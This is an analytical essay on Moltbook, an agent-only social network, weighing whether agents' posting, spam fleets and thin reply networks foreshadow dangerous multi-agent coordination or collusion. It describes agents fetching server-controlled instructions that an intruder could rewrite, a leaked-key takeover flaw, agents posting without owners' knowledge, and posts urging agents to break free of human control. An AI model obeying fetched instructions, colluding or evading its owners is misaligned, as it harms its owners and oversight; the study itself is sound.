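# Whether AI agents' behaviour on social platforms foreshadows dangerous coordination

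## What are agent platforms, and what is the dispute about?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and memory, so that it can take actions, such as reading a mailbox, running a program or calling a web service, as well as answer questions. An agent platform is a forum or network on which agents with many owners do most of the posting. The best known is Moltbook, a Reddit-style discussion site that the American entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched on 28 January 2026. Under its rules, people may read the site, but only agents may post, comment and vote. Within days the agents appeared to be founding a religion, complaining about their owners and proposing to talk in private. Some researchers and technologists saw an early form of a serious danger, in which groups of AI systems act together against human interests. Others saw language models imitating Reddit, with people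 behind many of the most striking posts.

Moltbook had predecessors. In 2023, Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford put 25 language-model agents in a simulated small town. The researchers gave one agent the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party, and word of it spread from agent to agent. Chirper, a Twitter-like network for chatbots, opened the same year. Unlike the agents in the Stanford town, those on Moltbook were working assistants. Thousands of separate people ran them for their own purposes and often gave them access to their email and calendars.

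### How an agent takes part

Most Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, a free program that the developer Peter Steinberger first released as Clawdbot and has renamed twice. OpenClaw supplies the agent's loop, tools and files. It has no language model of its own, so the owner connects it to one such as Claude, GPT or Gemini.

Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide from a university research group that runs such agents, describes a text file called SOUL.md that holds the agent's personality, values and communication style. The agent reads this file at the start of every session. If its owner writes there that it is a melancholy philosopher, its posts on Moltbook will probably be melancholy and philosophical.

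To join Moltbook, the agent needs the site's skill, which in OpenClaw means a file of instructions for a task. The owner gives the agent a link to this file. According to a 30 January blog post by the programmer Simon Willison, the file contained commands for registering an account, reading posts, writing posts and comments, and opening new communities. The agent runs the registration command itself and gets back a key that identifies it to the site. In the copy of the skill on ClawHub, a public collection of OpenClaw skills, the agent must then send its owner a link, and the owner claims the account by confirming an email address and posting a tweet.

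A timer called the heartbeat wakes the agent at intervals, so it can act on Moltbook without waiting for its owner to mention the site. The default interval is 30 minutes, or an hour with some kinds of Anthropic login, according to OpenClaw's documentation page *Heartbeat*. At each beat, the software sends the model a standard message with instructions to read a checklist named HEARTBEAT.md and "follow it strictly", or to return a short acknowledgement if nothing needs attention. Owners use the checklist for errands such as scanning an inbox for urgent mail.

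Moltbook's skill file instructs the agent to add an entry for Moltbook to this checklist. In the version Willison quoted, the entry tells the agent to fetch a second file of instructions from Moltbook's server, follow it, and record the time if at least four hours have passed since its last visit. With the default timer, the agent would visit the forum on about one beat in eight. The ClawHub copy sets the interval at 30 minutes, so the agent would visit on every beat. Willison disliked the arrangement because whoever controls the site, whether its owner or an intruder, can rewrite the instructions that every participating agent repeatedly fetches.

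Glama's *Moltbook*, a set of third-party notes, describes an agent's routine for a visit. The agent fetches the instructions, checks for a newer version of the skill, looks at its direct messages and reads the feed. It considers posting if at least a day has passed since its last post, and then it explores, upvotes and comments. The notes call the routine a "gentle reminder", not a hard requirement. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) describes the forum. Posts belong to topic communities, which Moltbook calls submolts. Agents vote posts up or down and reply to posts or to other replies, so each discussion grows as a tree. The feed can rank posts by score, and agents can subscribe to submolts or follow other agents, much as on Reddit.

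According to the current documentation, heartbeats run by default in the agent's main session, so whatever the agent reads on the forum enters the same conversation as its owner's tasks. The software also doesn't send a heartbeat's output to anyone unless the owner chooses a destination, so an agent can visit the forum and post without its owner hearing about it.

A post can therefore come from the model's training, the owner's files and prompts, the instructions from Moltbook's server (which already suggest posting, voting and commenting), or what other agents have written in the feed or in messages. Only the last of these lets one agent influence another, and behaviour on Moltbook is difficult to interpret mainly because this influence is hard to distinguish from the other sources.

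### From launch to October 2026

The site's reported numbers grew quickly, as did doubts about them. Less than a week after the launch, Schlicht told NBC News that more than 37,000 agents had used the site and more than a million people had visited to watch, according to Mediafax's *Moltbook*, a Romanian report of the interview. He let his own agent, Clawd Clawderberg, largely run the site, where it greeted newcomers, deleted spam and banned offenders. The site's claimed total soon reached 1.4 million agents. Afisha Daily's *Появилась соцсеть для ИИ-агентов*, a Russian magazine's account of those first days, reported this figure but cautioned that the security researcher Gal Nagli had written that he registered 500,000 accounts himself with a single OpenClaw agent.

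The same account describes the religion, Crustafarianism, which worships the lobster. One user said that his agent had invented the faith while he slept, built a website for it, written its tenets and begun to preach. The tenets include the beliefs that memory is sacred, that the heartbeat is prayer and that context is consciousness. They nearly restate the software's configuration in religious terms, since the agents wake on a timer and keep their memory in text files. Sixty-four "prophets" had joined, each allowed to add verses to the scripture.

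On 31 January Moltbook went offline for a time while its operators reset the agents' keys and fixed a database flaw that could have let outsiders take control of any agent on the site. By the tenth day, according to Digital Watch's *Moltbook*, the site counted 1.7 million agents and a little over 240,000 posts. Even if every post came from a different agent, about six in seven agents had never posted.

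Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March for an undisclosed price, and Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr joined its AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook* reports that the site claimed at that point to have roughly 2.8 million registered agents, nearly 19,000 submolts, around 2 million posts and more than 13 million comments.

De Marzo and his co-authors collected posts and comments through Moltbook's public interface from 27 January 2026, the day before the public launch, to 6 October. They found 184,909 agents that had posted or commented at least once, with a total of about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments. They calculate that these agents make up 12% of registered accounts, but they use the early count of 1.5 million accounts. The share is below 7% of the 2.8 million that Moltbook claimed in March. The count of agents is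 also cumulative, so it includes an agent that left one comment in February and never returned.

The number of agents posting or commenting each week peaked near 124,000 during the launch, then fell to less than a tenth of that. By the autumn, only a few tens of agents a day were writing anything for the first time, but the site still received about 10,000 posts and several tens of thousands of comments a day. Fewer than about 12,400 agents were therefore writing some 70,000 posts a week, an average of at least five or six each.

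Some of the raw volume is also spam. De Marzo and colleagues excluded from their analysis 33,578 posts that spam bots had flooded with comments. These were under 1% of all posts but carried about 10 million comments, around half of everything stored. From June onwards, their crawler also caught only about 85% of new posts as they appeared, but that shortfall is too small to produce a tenfold decline. The number of agents that only read and vote is a larger unknown, because the count of active agents does not include them.

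### What the early commentators thought they saw

Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had since left, called Moltbook "one of the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent things" he had seen. "Takeoff" means a period in which AI improves very fast and slips out of human control. Elon Musk went further and spoke of "the very early stages of the singularity". Within days, Karpathy was calling Moltbook "a dumpster fire" and warning people not to run the software on their own computers.

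The second remark is at best a partial retraction of the first, though observers often describe it as a retraction. It is about whether Moltbook was safe to connect to, and a site can be both a security disaster and a sign of things to come. Someone who worries about crowds of agents taking instructions from strangers has reason to hold both views.

Some sceptics doubted Moltbook's value but took the underlying technology seriously. Willison called the content "complete slop" and thought that the agents were playing out science-fiction scenarios from their training data, but he also saw Moltbook as evidence that agents had become much more powerful over the preceding months. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said at a conference on 3 February that Moltbook might well be a passing fad but that OpenClaw was not. Others were more dismissive. In *MIT Technology Review* on 6 February,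 Will Douglas Heaven called the whole thing "peak AI theater". Digital Watch similarly argued that the agents were remixing human material under human direction.

The two sides disagree about whether a crowd of such agents, left to talk, does anything together that one agent would not do alone, and whether any such behaviour would carry over to settings where more is at stake. They are less cleanly split than the headlines suggested. Hardly any sceptics denied that the agents could take actions, and the case for alarm rarely depended on the lobster scripture being profound.

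### What could go wrong when agents meet

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies the failures of groups of AI agents by how far the agents' goals agree and whether the people concerned want the agents to cooperate.

Hammond and his co-authors call it miscoordination when agents have the same goal but fail to fit their actions together. They demonstrated it with two copies of GPT-3.5, now a very old model, one fine-tuned on American driving rules and the other on Indian ones. The American rules require drivers to pull over to the right for an ambulance, and the Indian rules to the left. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the fine-tuning. Each fine-tuned model followed its own convention correctly. A convention is one of several equally good ways of acting that a group settles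 on because others do, so it doesn't work when half the drivers follow a different one.

Hammond and his co-authors use "conflict" for cases where agents' goals overlap but aren't identical, and at least one agent could have done better without another doing worse. Economists say such outcomes lie off the Pareto frontier. War and overfishing are examples. Hammond and his co-authors cite the GovSim benchmark of Piatti and colleagues, who in 2024 had 15 language models share a fishing lake, a pasture and a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced models prevented the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases.

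Collusion is successful cooperation that harms people outside the group. From 2017, many German petrol stations adopted software that sets prices based partly on what competitors do. Margins then rose by 28% in places with two competing stations and by 9% across markets with any competition. Hammond and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the algorithms had learned to keep prices up. They infer this from margins, since there is no record of the algorithms agreeing on anything. But it may make no sense to ask about intent in simple systems, and motorists pay more whether or not the algorithms intended to collude.

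The fear about Moltbook is mostly a fear of collusion in this broad sense, coordination among agents that harms a third party such as their owners or the public. A post about plotting against humans is not yet collusion, because nobody has been harmed. If the agents on a forum prove very bad at working together, collusion is less of a worry, but they may also fail at tasks that need cooperation, such as sharing a road or a lake. Hammond and his co-authors expect miscoordination to fade as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. They don't expect this of the other failures, because more capable agents may produce worse results when their goals conflict with the outcome people want.

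### Acting together and acting alike

Agents' behaviour is correlated when they do the same thing because they share a model, a prompt or an input. For example, a thousand agents might post about lobsters on the same morning because Moltbook's operator added a line to the instruction file. The agents would not be responding to one another, so removing one would not change the other 999 posts.

Now suppose the thousand agents are translating a long document. Each reads the forum to see which pages others have claimed and takes a free one. If one agent drops out, the others change what they do, because its pages still need translating. This is coordination, in which agents adjust their actions to one another's to reach a result that depends on their combined actions.

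Plain imitation falls between the two. An agent that reads a lobster joke and writes another has responded to its neighbour, and might not have written the joke otherwise, but no joint result depends on the copy. Removing an agent and watching how the others behave is therefore a good test for influence. Showing coordination also requires evidence that the agents' adjustments serve an outcome that no agent's action brings about alone.

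These are especially hard to tell apart on Moltbook, because its agents run the same software, fetch the same instructions and draw on a handful of models. Hammond and his co-authors point out that when two systems' decisions line up, information must have passed between the processes behind them, but a common cause can explain this as well as communication can. They also consider the similarity a danger in itself, because many agents built on a few underlying models share those models' biases and security holes, and can all fail in the same way at the same time without planning to.

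The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because agents could in theory cooperate without exchanging messages. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. An agent facing a near-copy of itself might reason that the copy will probably choose as it does, and so cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter called this superrationality in 1983. Hammond and his co-authors note that AI agents are unusually likely to be in this position, since many of them are built on the same chatbot. Whether current agents reason this way on a forum is a separate question, and the deletion test still works in ordinary cases.

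### What "precursor" might mean

People who call Moltbook a precursor of dangerous coordination can mean different things, and evidence against one meaning may not count against the others.

They may mean that the platform's population will itself become dangerous as it grows, runs on better models and gains more access to the world, until it organises something harmful. This is the most natural reading of Musk's remark about very early stages. The activity figures bear directly on this claim and count against it. The population has shrunk more than tenfold since its first weeks and gains only a few tens of new active members a day, so it is not becoming dangerous through growth. Meta could change that by connecting Moltbook to its own products, or another platform could take its place, but the claim would then rest on a forecast of those developments rather than on the current trend.

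A different claim is that the agents on Moltbook display a mechanism that will later work in more capable groups. Agents read a shared board, take up ideas or instructions from it, and write back to it for others to find. If a dangerous group would organise itself this way, it hardly matters how many accounts Moltbook has or whether it still exists next year. Altman's and Willison's remarks both leave room for this reading, since Altman dismissed the site but not the software, and Willison scorned the content but respected the capability. The claim depends on whether the mechanism is really at work on Moltbook and whether the same one would operate elsewhere, and popular screenshots don't settle either question.

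The claim that sounds weakest is that measurements on platforms predict later harm. For example, groups with high reciprocity (the share of links that run both ways, as when A and B reply to each other) might be the ones that later collude when they have tools and a reason. Such a measure could be useful even if nobody understood why it worked. But this claim also requires the most evidence, because checking a prediction takes cases of harm to compare it with. There were none in the first week of February 2026, when most of the famous remarks about Moltbook appeared.

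## How much of the behaviour was the agents' own?

The posts that made Moltbook famous are evidence about AI agents only if the agents came up with them. Owners could supply the ideas in several ways, and people who ran no agent could also post.

The simplest way for an owner to control what an agent posts is to prompt it directly. The owner tells the agent to write a manifesto, and the agent writes and posts it. Readers of the site can't distinguish that manifesto from a post the agent made on its own timer.

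Owners also shape posts in advance through the personality file. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, ran thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 sessions each. Four of them differed only in personality. The agent told to speak rarely averaged 9 words per post or comment, and the one told to explain things averaged 261. A "contrarian" used phrases of disagreement about three times as often as an agent with the default files. Changing the language model affected length less, with averages between 92 and 216 words. The setup slightly favoured an effect of personality, because the message that woke these agents told them to engage "per your SOUL.md personality". The researchers also tried each personality on only one agent.

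*When Agents Talk* (2026) argues that an agent is more like a programmable persona than an independent actor, because its owner's files determine its beliefs and topics. This claim is too strong for agents whose owners changed nothing. The default agent in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues had no special beliefs or topics, but it still took part in eight communities.

Moltbook's skill file also contained suggestions for posts, such as "share something you helped your human with today". In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) found "my human" and similar phrases in 17.2% of early content. The instructions contained this wording, though many readers took it for a spontaneous agent dialect.

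### 1.5 million agents and 17,000 owners

*Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the cybersecurity firm Wiz, describes how people could post on the site without an agent. Anyone with a key could send a web request containing any text, and it would appear as an agent's post. Wiz examined the site's database at the end of January and found that about 17,000 people owned the site's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. The site did not limit how fast anyone could register accounts, and it could not check whether a language model was behind one. Gal Nagli of Wiz concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

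The average of 88 accounts per owner is a poor guide to who was posting, because most accounts never posted. Nagli claimed to have registered 500,000 accounts himself, which would be a third of the total. Li identified 18,651 owners for a dataset of 55,932 agents that had written something. If those owners cover all the agents, each had an average of about three that posted. The average of 88 is therefore a stronger reason to doubt Moltbook's headcount than to doubt the posts.

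The open database is a bigger problem for anyone studying the posts. The security researcher Jameson O'Reilly independently found the same hole. According to Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents*, it exposed every agent's secret key, so a stranger could post as any of them. 404 Media verified the exposure and broke the story. Researchers at Wiz also found that they could edit existing posts without logging in, and they changed one to prove it. Moltbook closed that route at 00:44 UTC on 1 February. Wiz doesn't claim that anyone forged the famous posts this way, but outsiders could have changed the record of who wrote what in the first four days.

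Moltbook later added a challenge meant to let in machines and keep out people, but *When Agents Talk* describes people getting round it to run bulk spam. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) reports that the challenge also briefly suspended eudaemon_0, an agent that once published two comments of over 700 characters each within a thousandth of a second.

### Li's timing method

Li tried to separate prompted agents from self-running ones by looking at when they posted. An agent on a scheduled heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals. People prompt agents at irregular times, so the intervals between a prompted agent's posts should vary more.

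The measure is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by their mean. If an agent's gaps are 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours, the mean is 4 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.71 hours, so the coefficient is about 0.18. If another agent's gaps are 0.5, 1, 12 and 2.5 hours, the mean is also 4 hours, but the standard deviation is about 4.68 hours and the coefficient is about 1.17. Dividing by the mean lets us compare an agent that posts hourly fairly with one that posts daily.

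Li counted agents below 0.5 as leaning autonomous and those above 1.0 as leaning human, and treated the range between as unclear. The calculation used posts only, because agents often write comments in reaction to something, at no fixed time. The full data cover 226,938 posts by 55,932 agents over 14 days. Li required at least five posts per agent, which left 9,838 agents to classify:

| Coefficient of variation | Li's reading | Agents | Share |
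|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Leaning autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Leaning human | 5,387 | 54.8% |

These shares exclude the 82% of agents that had posted fewer than five times. Of all the agents that posted, just under 10% were in the human-leaning group and under 3% were in the autonomous-leaning group.

### Why a machine can look irregular

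An agent that sometimes decides not to post when it visits will post at uneven intervals. If it visits exactly every four hours and posts at each visit with probability *p*, regardless of what it did before, the gaps between its posts have a coefficient of variation of √(1 − *p*). That is about 0.71 if it posts at half its visits and about 0.89 if it posts at one in five. The coefficient falls below 0.5 only if the agent posts at more than three-quarters of its visits, so Li's method would usually classify it as unclear even though no human intervenes.

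Lewis lists several other ordinary events that can push an agent's score past 1.0. Another agent may mention it, the site may rate-limit it so that it retries later, its owner may shut the laptop, or the owner's credit with the model provider may run out. Lewis concludes that regular timing can establish that a machine is posting, but irregular timing is only evidence that a person is.

The same doubts apply to the daily rhythm that Zhang, Mei and colleagues found in nine days of Moltbook data in *Agents in the Wild* (2026). Activity peaked during North American and European business hours, and they took this as indirect evidence that people ran most agents interactively. But an agent running on a laptop stops when its owner closes it at night, even if the owner has never told the agent what to post.

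Regular timing is an imperfect sign of autonomy, because a person can write a script that posts on a schedule. In Li's data, a group of posts titled "CLAW Mint" came out as 64% autonomous. CLAW is a cryptocurrency token, and Zhang and colleagues identify the posting of its minting command as the largest operation on the site that appeared to have a single operator. A person had decided what every post would contain, even though the posts went out automatically on a timer.

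Timing can show that a machine wrote something, but not who chose the subject. In eleven days, eudaemon_0 produced 310 posts and 6,224 comments. Nearly a fifth of the comments came less than a second after the previous one, too fast for a human to have typed them. The agent wrote mostly about trust between agents, and Lewis notes that its job was to build a security tool in that area for its owner.

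The agent eudaemon_0 also picked up the word *isnād* from another agent, AI-Noon, which worked for a Muslim household and had religious traditions in its configuration. An *isnād* is the chain of narrators that Islamic scholars use to authenticate a saying of the Prophet. AI-Noon and then eudaemon_0 applied the idea to checking agents' memories and software. In Lewis's data, 4,618 posts and comments by other agents contain the word. The tradition came from AI-Noon's configuration, but agents spread it and found a new use for it, so this behaviour doesn't fit well under either "human" or "autonomous".

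### What the shutdown can and cannot confirm

Li had no list of posts that people were known to have prompted, so the labels had to be checked against other evidence. In an early analysis of 7,807 agents, other signs of human prompting were more common among agents with irregular timing. For instance, owners with no Twitter followers were behind 18.3% of the most regular agents and 28.5% of the most irregular. In the full data, Li found almost no link between timing and either the content signals or ownership. Cramér's V, which measures association from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), was 0.04 for both.

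Li's abstract still describes the signals as converging. In the discussion, Li instead treats their independence as informative, since an agent running on its own may post advertisements and a prompted one may post philosophy. That's reasonable, but signals that measure something else can't confirm the timing measure. Li accepts this and relies mainly on evidence from the shutdown that followed the security breach.

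Moltbook reset every agent's key during the shutdown, so owners had to log their agents in again. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li infers that human-operated agents came back first.

However, every agent needed its owner to log it in, even one that nobody ever prompts. An agent that returned quickly had an attentive owner, but that owner may well leave the posting to the agent. Elsewhere, Li gives the opposite explanation for a high share of regular agents on 3–6 February, writing that heartbeat-driven agents needed no manual reconfiguration and resumed before human operators did.

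The outage alone may have created much of the difference. An agent that posts exactly every four hours might have ten recorded gaps, one of them the 44-hour outage. Its mean gap would then be 8 hours and its standard deviation 12, so it would score 1.5 and count as human-leaning. Li describes discarding gaps shorter than a second but mentions no correction for the outage. The outage affects the score of every agent that posted both before and after it, and the first agents to return probably include many of these.

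Li's shorter time windows fit this explanation. The autonomous-leaning share was 47.9% in the days just after the restart and 39.3% for 7–10 February, compared with 15.3% for the full fortnight. Some of that difference arises because agents look steadier over a few days than over two weeks.

The comparison figure is also doubtful. Li gives the overall rate of irregular timing as both 36.9% and 54.8%. The 36.9% matches the early count, which included agents with only three posts, while the 54.8% comes from the full count. If the 87.7% rate among early returners belongs with the full count, it exceeds the overall rate by 33 percentage points, rather than the 51 in Li's comparison.

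Even the length of the shutdown is uncertain. In the methods section, Li dates it from 17:35 UTC on 31 January to 13:25 on 3 February, which is about 68 hours. Everywhere else Li uses 44 hours, which would fit a start on 1 February. With either start date, there should have been no activity on the site on 2 February, but Lewis quotes a post from that day, and Li counts 101 comments from a group of spam accounts. Li says in a note that the work took under three weeks from data collection to manuscript, relied heavily on AI coding tools and may contain errors.

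Li's figures therefore don't establish that people prompted 55% of the agents, or any other share. The method is better at identifying some accounts that clearly ran on a schedule.

### Tracing the viral posts

Li also looked for the origin of six themes that had made headlines. For each theme, Li found the earliest post or comment containing a relevant keyword and checked the timing of the agent that wrote it. Li then compared how common each theme was before the shutdown and after the restart.

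| Theme | Timing of the first author | Fall in share after the restart | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Likely human-seeded |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Likely human-seeded |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Likely human-seeded |
| Hostility to humans | Unclear | 7.2-fold | Likely human-seeded |
| "My human" | Too few posts | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the platform |
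| Secret languages | Too few posts | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

None of the six began with a clearly autonomous agent, which Li emphasises, but only four of the first authors had posted enough to classify. Since 15.3% of classifiable agents lean autonomous, four picked at random would include none of them about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51), and at least three of the four would be irregular about 39% of the time. People may have seeded the themes, but chance would explain the result nearly as well.

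Li's test for human seeding is also easy to meet. A theme counted as human-seeded if its first author had irregular timing or if its share more than halved after the restart, and hostility to humans met only one of these conditions. But "my human" fell almost fourfold, and Li attributes that theme to the platform's instructions, so a steep fall alone isn't evidence of human prompting. A theme's share could also fall because its novelty wore off or because the mix of posts changed. Casual social posts fell by about 60% across the restart, while promotional ones grew.

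For consciousness, Li's search led to a post of 28 January about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li thought it too sophisticated for an agent working alone and more like careful human writing. This argument is weak, because language models readily produce such essays. The post appears to be "Error Correction is Everywhere", which Lewis cites and which was posted by an agent called Dominus. That night Dominus published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one. Software was certainly doing the posting, though Dominus's owner may still have suggested the topic.

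More direct evidence of human involvement comes from checks of individual screenshots. Li recounts that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, found that several of the most viral screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on Moltbook. His checks don't depend on assumptions about agents' heartbeats. But they cover only a handful of images, chosen because they had spread, so they are better evidence of what the public saw than of what happened on the rest of the forum.

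### Accounts run in bulk

Four accounts, EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone, wrote 131,399 comments, or 32% of those Li collected for the period to 5 February. Nearly all of their comments with usable timestamps date from 5 February. At least two of the four commented on the same post in 877 cases, typically 12 seconds apart, as if a script were going through the site and posting from each account in turn. Li concludes that one person controlled all four.

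Zhang and his co-authors used a separate dataset and found that the same four accounts wrote about 28% of comments. The finding that these accounts wrote a large share of the comments is therefore well supported, even though the studies differ on the totals for individual accounts. The evidence for a single operator is slightly weaker, because Li found that the four accounts' comments were more varied than those of ordinary agents. This could mean that there were several operators, or one who deliberately varied the prompts.

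Three of the four accounts also wrote posts calling for agents to break free of human control, and these were three of the site's four highest-scoring posts. The highest-scoring post, "NUCLEAR WAR", came from a different account and had 730,718 upvotes. Zhang and colleagues count only 27,269 agents in their data, so that would be about 27 upvotes per agent. They also describe a post with working code for exploiting a flaw in the voting system. A high score on Moltbook in those weeks is therefore poor evidence that agents liked the post.

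Zhang and his co-authors searched more widely for accounts with a common operator, looking for four signs: identical text under different names, names that differ only by a number, agents that reply to themselves, and pairs of agents that are active at the same times. To measure the last sign, they split time into ten-minute windows and divided the number in which both agents were active by the number in which at least one was. For one pair, both agents were active in 61 of 64 windows, or 95%. The largest group of numbered names, coalition_node, had 141 members. In the CLAW operation, accounts under 136 names posted the same command 2,411 times.

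In all, 3,734 agents, or 13.7%, matched at least one sign. Some of the signs are weak. For example, 1,183 agents replied to themselves, which reveals nothing about who owns them. If none of those agents matched another sign, excluding them would leave 2,551, or 9.4%. Zhang and colleagues call their findings "consistent with" clusters under one owner in the paper, but on their project page they state as fact that single operators control the clusters.

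Li's figure was much higher, with 31% of agents in groups that shared a base name. But Li removed endings such as "bot" and "ai" before comparing names, and one of the largest groups was "Gpt", which many unconnected owners might choose. The share of agents under bulk control is probably closer to Zhang's figure, though neither method would catch an operator who picked unrelated names and varied the text.

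### One person with hundreds of agents

These results suggest that the agents weren't conspiring, which tends to reassure people who think Moltbook was mostly theatre, but a person who can direct hundreds of agents is also a danger. Zhang and colleagues found the same families of accounts, such as FloClaw and xmolt, when they searched for shared operators, leaked credentials and token promotion. They warn that one malicious operator could combine such activities, and that safety measures applied to each agent separately would not stop this. Each account may do nothing alarming enough to trigger a check.

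Spammers ran fleets of fake accounts long before language models existed. Language models let each account write something different. The comments from Li's four commenters already looked more varied than those from ordinary agents, and filters that search for duplicate text would miss much of their output.

A scripted fleet's behaviour is correlated because one operator controls it, not because the agents coordinate with each other, and it ends when someone stops the operator. Limits on registration, checks on ownership and ordinary fraud enforcement can all help against such fleets. They would do little about the danger that made Moltbook famous, which is that agents with separate, honest owners might begin working together against those owners' interests.

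Both dangers would be present if an operator gave a fleet of agents a goal and left them to divide up the work. The agents would then be coordinating among themselves, and a person would be responsible for the aim but perhaps not for the methods. The CLAW accounts were far from this case, since they only had to post the same line.

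## Do the agents respond to one another?

Even if agents had written every post on Moltbook without human help, they would have been coordinating only if they adjusted to one another, as agents do when they divide up the pages of a translation. If a thousand agents each comment on a popular post and nobody reads the comments, the post's author has influenced the agents, but they can't divide up a job or change a plan together.

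Moltbook's public data do not record what an agent reads. Researchers have therefore looked for response mainly in comments, which show who answered whom.

### Measuring response

Most studies draw the forum as a network, with an arrow from each agent to every agent it has answered. Reciprocity is the share of arrows that have a matching arrow in the opposite direction. Suppose agent A comments on posts by B and C, while B and D comment on posts by A. Two of the four arrows (A to B and B to A) match each other, so reciprocity is 50%.

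The depth of a thread is the length of its longest chain of replies. If ten agents comment on a post and none replies to another, the depth is 1. If another agent replies to one of those comments and the commenter replies back, the depth is 3. The width is the largest number of comments at any one level, so ten direct comments give a width of 10.

The share of posts that receive any comment is a cruder measure, because an automatic greeting counts as much as a careful reply.

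Researchers also measure how unevenly attention is distributed among agents, often with the Gini coefficient. The coefficient is 0 if every agent receives the same number of upvotes and close to 1 if one agent receives nearly all of them. If one of ten agents receives every upvote, it is 0.9.

None of these measures directly shows whether agents respond to one another. If agent A comments on B's post and B comments on A's, the link counts as mutual even if B never saw A's comment.

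### Much talk and few exchanges

Moltbook's content looked very social. Zhang and colleagues ran keyword searches on nine days of data from 27,269 agents and counted 99,952 mentions of governance and 81,219 of cooperation. They also counted 50 submolts about religion, and 13,644 posts friendly to humans against 646 hostile ones. They describe this as a society that emerged within three to five days. But keyword searches only detect talk about governing, not whether any agent obeyed. Crustafarianism's submolt was famous but had only 153 posts and 51 subscribers.

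The same researchers found very little exchange between agents. Reciprocity was 4.1%, with 3,083 mutual pairs in a network of 148,273 directed links. 55.1% of posts received no comments. Of the comments, 88.8% answered the post itself and only 0.09% were more than one level below that. About half of all comments were exact copies of a template, and one text appeared 10,637 times. Zhang and his co-authors call the gap between the content and the interaction an "illusion of sociality".

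They also claim that the agents who discuss consciousness most interact least, but their own figures don't support this. They sorted agents into four groups by how much the agents used the language of identity. The group that used it most averaged 22.1 partners, well below the next group's 35.4, but the group that used it least averaged only 18.0.

In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) followed the site for the 40 days to 9 March and reached a similar view from 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments. Reciprocity was 3.3%, and 59.6% of posts had no comments. In 91.4% of the threads with comments, the original poster never commented. Posters on Reddit are also absent from most of their own threads, but they take part in roughly 30–40%.

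Their evidence that the comments ignored the posts is weaker. They report that comments shared few words with the posts they answered, but they put the overlap at 0.69% in one passage and 3.2% in another. Even a relevant reply can score low on their measure, which divides the number of distinct words two texts share by the number of distinct words in both together. A 20-word reply that takes five of its words from a 100-word post would score only 4.3%, if no word repeats within either text. They also ran a classifier trained on human arguments, which found no argumentative connection in 64.6% of cases. But a question or a thank-you can be a real response without arguing for anything, and the classifier did find a connection in the other 35.4%.

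Zerhoudi and colleagues identified six changes to Moltbook's instruction files from 41 archived snapshots and compared their dates with the agents' activity. Agents responded at once to hard limits and to changes in the checklist they ran at each heartbeat, but mostly ignored general advice such as "upvote good posts". In mid-February the site went from a very high volume of comments to 148,897 new posts a day with fewer than 10,000 comments. Daily posts halved after the heartbeat instructions were redesigned at the start of March. The researchers trace both shifts to the instructions. Thousands of agents changed their behaviour together because they had fetched the same file, so their behaviour was correlated on a very large scale.

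An agent may fail to return to its own thread because nothing in the checklist sends it back, and adding a line to the checklist might quickly change that. Low reciprocity in early 2026 is therefore good evidence of how these agents behaved, but it doesn't reliably indicate what they were able to do.

Many accounts were also active too briefly to form a relationship. Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, studied 15,083 accounts over the first twelve days and found that 46.3% acted only once. The median account was active for two and a half minutes. They counted two agents as a mutual pair only if each had commented on the other's posts, so an agent had to have both posted and commented to be in one. Only 26.7% of accounts had done both.

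About 1% of the links between agents in the data were reciprocated. This is very low, but higher than chance would produce. If the same number of links were placed at random among the 14,067 agents in the network, only about 0.055% would be reciprocated. Some agents may have been answering one another, though very active commenters also form many mutual links by accident.

### Why the figures differ

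| Study | Period in 2026 | Posts | Comments | Reciprocity | Posts without comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 28 January–5 February | 137,485 | 345,580 | 4.1% | 55.1% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January–9 March | 1,312,238 | 6.7 million | 3.3% | 59.6% |
| Price and colleagues | 28 January–8 February | 20,040 | 192,410 | 1.0% | about 7% |

Timing explains little of the difference in reciprocity, since the lowest and highest figures come from nearly the same days. The definition of reciprocity matters more. If A comments on B's post and B answers underneath, B's answer is a reply to a comment. Price and colleagues could not see such replies, so they missed the most natural way for a post's author to respond.

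They also collected at most 100 comments per post and far fewer posts than Zhang's team, even though their window was three days longer. Missing data like this lowers the measured reciprocity. If a crawler collects one arrow in five at random, the partner of each collected arrow has only a one-in-five chance of being in the data, so the measured reciprocity is a fifth of the true value. Their sample also leans heavily towards posts that had attracted comments, as the last column shows. The 1% is best read as a lower bound, which is how they describe their daily figures.

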